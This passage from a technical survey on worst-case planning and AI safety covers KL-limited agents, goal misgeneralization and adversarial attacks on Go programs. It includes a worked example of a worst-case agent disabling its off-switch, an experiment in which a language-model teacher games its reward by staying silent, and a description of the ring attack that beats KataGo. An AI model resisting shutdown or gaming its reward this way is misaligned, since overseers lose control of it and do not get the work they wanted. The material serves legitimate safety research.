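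Their argument uses the same kind of hypothesis as the precedent theorem. For every model of how the person behaves, there is a slightly more complicated one in which the person behaves the same way until event E happens and then maximizes the agent's reward regardless of the consequences. If E has never happened, both models fit the data equally well. A Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so it gives the reward-maximizing behavior some probability after E. The agent can then adopt that behavior with only a limited KL divergence from the imitator, which depends mainly on how long the descriptions of E and the reward are. More training data helps only by making the remaining unprecedented events more complicated, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes a minimum over its models, so the corresponding hypothesis makes it avoid E.

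In an experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply scored 0.5. With a KL limit of 20 for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which made the student silent too. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because once silence was the pattern, the imitation model also gave a high probability to more silence. Another language model judged the original teacher's conversations better 89% of the time. With a limit of 10, the teacher fell silent less consistently, but the original was still judged better 85% of the time. The experiment shows that an agent can switch an imitator to simple, unusual behavior with little KL divergence, but it does not test whether reward-maximizing plans are generally simple.

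The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30% and another gives them 50% each, the imitator uses 50% and 30% and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person, and it rules out any action the person would never take.

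The probability that the imitator asks for help tends to zero, but Cohen and colleagues know of no tractable way to compute the imitator's predictions. An ensemble might approximate the set of plausible models, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every important possibility.

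## Whether worst-case planning keeps agents safe in unfamiliar situations

A worst-case guarantee covers the models in the agent's uncertainty set. The claim that worst-case planning also keeps an agent safe in situations unlike its training needs more than that guarantee. The full argument has five premises:

1. The real environment is in the uncertainty set.
2. The agent is more uncertain where it knows less.
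3. The reward function is still right in the new situation.
4. The action that is best in the worst case does no serious harm.
5. Training produces the policy that the objective asks for.

If all five premises hold, the agent has a plan whose worst case is tolerable by the right standard, and the actual outcome can't be worse than that worst case. Each premise can fail even when the other four hold.

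### When the real environment is outside the set

The best way to defend the first premise is to make the set of models enormous. Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent can do this, but practical methods usually include only models within some distance of a nominal model. Cohen and Hutter object that these methods need roughly correct transition probabilities everywhere, so someone must already have observed every failure that the robust policy should avoid. A designer can remove this requirement by allowing any outcome for untried actions, but then the agent will hardly ever try one.

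A worst-case planner also gains nothing from preparing for models just outside the set it considers. Suppose a self-driving car earns more reward the closer it follows the car ahead, and the models in its set give stopping distances from 20 to 40 metres. The best worst-case plan is to follow at 40 metres, because a longer gap would reduce its reward without improving the worst case. If the road is icy and the car needs 80 metres to stop, it crashes.

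### Whether neural networks notice novelty

In small problems, an agent can count its records and use a wider error margin where it has few, so the second premise holds by construction. A neural network needs another signal, usually the disagreement among networks in an ensemble. This worked in Ni and colleagues' two-armed bandit, where the networks disagreed much more about the unseen arm.

Most larger tests use images or medical records instead of reinforcement learning. They typically report the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. In *probly* (2026), networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs were tested on images from elsewhere. Ensembles clearly outperformed a single network. Evidential models, which train one network to output its own uncertainty, were among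 the worst. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that the most reliable score was mutual information, which measures how much the ensemble members' predicted probabilities differ, though this can depend on how the unfamiliar data differ from the familiar data.

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar situations better than a single network and still do it poorly. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested whether five networks trained on intensive-care patients would flag newborns as unfamiliar. Disagreement among the networks scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a score based only on prediction confidence. If both groups' disagreement scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an agent that stopped to ask about 5% of the familiar patients would stop for only about 24% of the newborns.

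Ensembles can miss unfamiliar inputs because, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, they never compare a new input with the training data. They detect an unfamiliar input only if their members' predictions happen to differ. Suppose five networks learn from cool-weather data that tyres grip better as they warm up. All five may extend this trend to temperatures at which the rubber overheats and loses grip, and their agreement would make the wrong prediction look reliable.

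### When the reward leaves something out

Planning for the worst-case transitions does not protect against a wrong reward. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 per parcel minus 1 for each minute it takes. The road takes 5 minutes, and a shortcut across a flower bed takes 2 or 3. The designer tested the robot only on paved streets and never set a penalty for crushing flowers. The shortcut earns at least 7 under every transition kernel in the uncertainty set and the road earns 5, so a worst-case planner crosses the flower bed.

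The best defence is to include several reward functions in the uncertainty set, as in the example of the lava-avoiding robot. This protects the flowers only if at least one of those functions penalizes damage to them and the robot can tell flowers from grass.

### When the cautious choice does harm

Cohen and Hutter use pessimism to discourage novelty. The best argument for the fourth premise is that familiar actions have mostly turned out tolerably, so an agent that prefers them should rarely cause a disaster. But this argument assumes that familiar actions are still safe.

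Suppose an agent controls an overheating reactor and can either wait or start an untested backup pump. If it waits, the reactor suffers damage worth 100. If it starts the pump, the reactor cools, but a faulty pump would burst a pipe and cause damage worth 40.

| What the reward counts | Worst case of waiting | Worst case of starting the pump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All damage | −100 | −40 | Start the pump |
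| Damage to the pump and pipes only | 0 | −40 | Wait |

Both agents use the same models and the same worst-case rule. The second agent does nothing, which is the most harmful option. Asking a mentor does not solve this, because the agent still does nothing while it waits for an answer.

Worst-case planning can give an agent a reason to resist control. Suppose an agent expects a return of 10 if its operators leave it running and 2 if they switch it off. Disabling the switch takes effort but guarantees a return of 8. An agent that maximizes its average return and puts the chance of a shutdown at 10% leaves the switch alone, because it expects 9.2 from doing so. A worst-case agent disables the switch, because leaving it alone could return only 2.

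Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids causing unprecedented events, so it would probably leave the switch alone if nobody had ever disabled it. But that caution comes from the particular models in the agent's set, and the worst-case rule alone would not protect the switch. Cohen and Hutter also cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

### The mouse that learned to find the corner

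The strongest argument for the fifth premise is that robust value iteration provably finds the best worst-case policy for a small rectangular problem. No comparable proof exists for large neural networks, and training may end with a policy that scores well for the wrong reason.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so a mouse that always heads for that corner does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse navigates skilfully to an empty corner. This is called goal misgeneralization. The mouse has learned a proxy goal, "go to the corner", even though the reward function was correct throughout.

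They call each maze a level. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal can fall short of the best true return by more than C. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses no return on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is within α of the best possible. If training can produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may produce this one.

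Once deployed, the same policy can lose more than βC on average, where β is the share of distinguishing levels the agent meets in deployment. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem proves only that such a policy can pass. Whether training produces it depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

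### Why worst-case regret rules out the wrong goal

Training can instead minimize the highest expected regret over all possible mixtures of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training comes within ε of the minimum, the policy's average return in use is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels.

The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level and has no regret. The minimum regret is therefore zero, and the trained policy's regret is at most ε for every mixture, including the one it meets in use. If the agent sees only part of the level, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no policy can avoid. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mixture.

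To see how this differs from the other objectives, suppose the cheese is in the corner in 98% of training levels, elsewhere in 1%, and behind solid walls in 1%. Reaching the cheese earns 0.9.

| | Mouse that seeks cheese | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Return, cheese in the corner | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Return, cheese elsewhere | 0.9 | 0 |
| Return, cheese behind walls | 0 | 0 |
| Average return | 0.891 | 0.882 |
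| Worst-case return | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-case regret | 0 | 0.9 |

The two mice have nearly the same average return, and the impossible mazes make their worst-case returns equal. An appendix to the paper proves more generally that a policy can maximize worst-case return and still earn no more in the other levels than the best policy earns in the least rewarding level.

The failure also appeared in training. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had adversaries select levels with low returns, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. Mice trained this way did badly everywhere, even when the cheese was in its usual corner.

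### Results in three grid worlds

The main experiments compared domain randomization, which maximizes average return, with two environment design methods that train on levels with high estimated regret. Prioritized level replay stores and reuses such levels, and ACCEL also edits them to make similar ones. Besides the corner task, the experiments included a second task in which the cheese usually lay on a dish and a third in which the mouse needed keys to open chests. In the third task, keys were scarce in most training levels but plentiful in the test levels, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves wasted time collecting them.

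With domain randomization, the mouse pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in the corner and key tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. ACCEL did well in all three tasks even at 0.001%, the smallest positive share tested, but only when a separate program solved each maze to calculate the exact regret.

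Such a program is rarely available outside simple mazes. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. In the key task, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The agent seldom got high returns by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimate probably understated its shortfall there.

Training for longer helped less than training on better levels. In the dish task, when distinguishing levels were rarest, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization prevented less misgeneralization than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods. How the maze was encoded also mattered. The dish took up six channels of the mouse's input and the cheese took up one. When the dish also took up only one, even domain randomization coped fairly well with rare distinguishing levels.

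All of this assumes that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. In effect, the theorem assumes the first and third premises of the safety argument. When no training level was distinguishing, ACCEL still succeeded if its edits could move the cheese anywhere, but failed if they couldn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in exactly these rare distinguishing levels. They suggest other approaches, such as agents that ask an expert, if designers can't produce any distinguishing levels before deployment.

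One experiment does suggest that regret-based training may help on levels outside the training set. When the cheese was always near the corner during training, some mice trained this way still learned to find it anywhere in the maze, while those trained with domain randomization did not.

Even a policy with no regret can cause a disaster, if every other policy would cause one at least as bad.

### Go programs and opponents they never met

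The board game Go avoids several of these difficulties. The program has the exact rules, winning is the right reward, and losing a game harms nobody. Strong programs learn by playing against themselves, which ideally produces a policy that no opponent can exploit. If such a program loses to a weak opponent, training probably did not produce the intended policy, and the program probably failed to detect the danger.

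Both happened to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attack in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary learned this by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It won 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack without a computer. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo "remains confident of victory" many moves after its position is lost.

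Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first came from the developers of the Go program KataGo, who had added hand-made attack positions to its training. For the second, the researchers ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. Visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level.

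| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games used 6% as much computation in training as its victim, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. More search sometimes helped the victims. The second adversary won only 4% of games when its victim used 4,096 visits.

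The defences worked against attacks the programs had already seen. During the nine rounds, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. But small changes to the ring, which human players handle easily, defeated it again. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work.

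The vision transformer also lost, so the older network design was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that meets only copies of itself gains little from exploring unusual positions. If rings are rare in self-play, misjudging them barely lowers the program's average reward, just as ignoring the cheese barely lowered the mouse's. Several other Go programs lost to the same attack, so even an ensemble of separately developed programs might agree on the wrong answer.

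Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* that a network mixing the two designs lowered the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 recorded games by the original adversary and did not train a new one. KataGo's developers had already shown that a program can learn to resist a fixed attack.

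The newest program that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has kept training since, so current versions may do better. The weakness also appears outside Go. In another game, tested in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a newly trained opponent learned to beat the best policy from every two-player training method, so none of those policies was close to equilibrium.

In all these tests the defending policy stayed fixed while its opponent learned. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender during use as well, but they did not test this.
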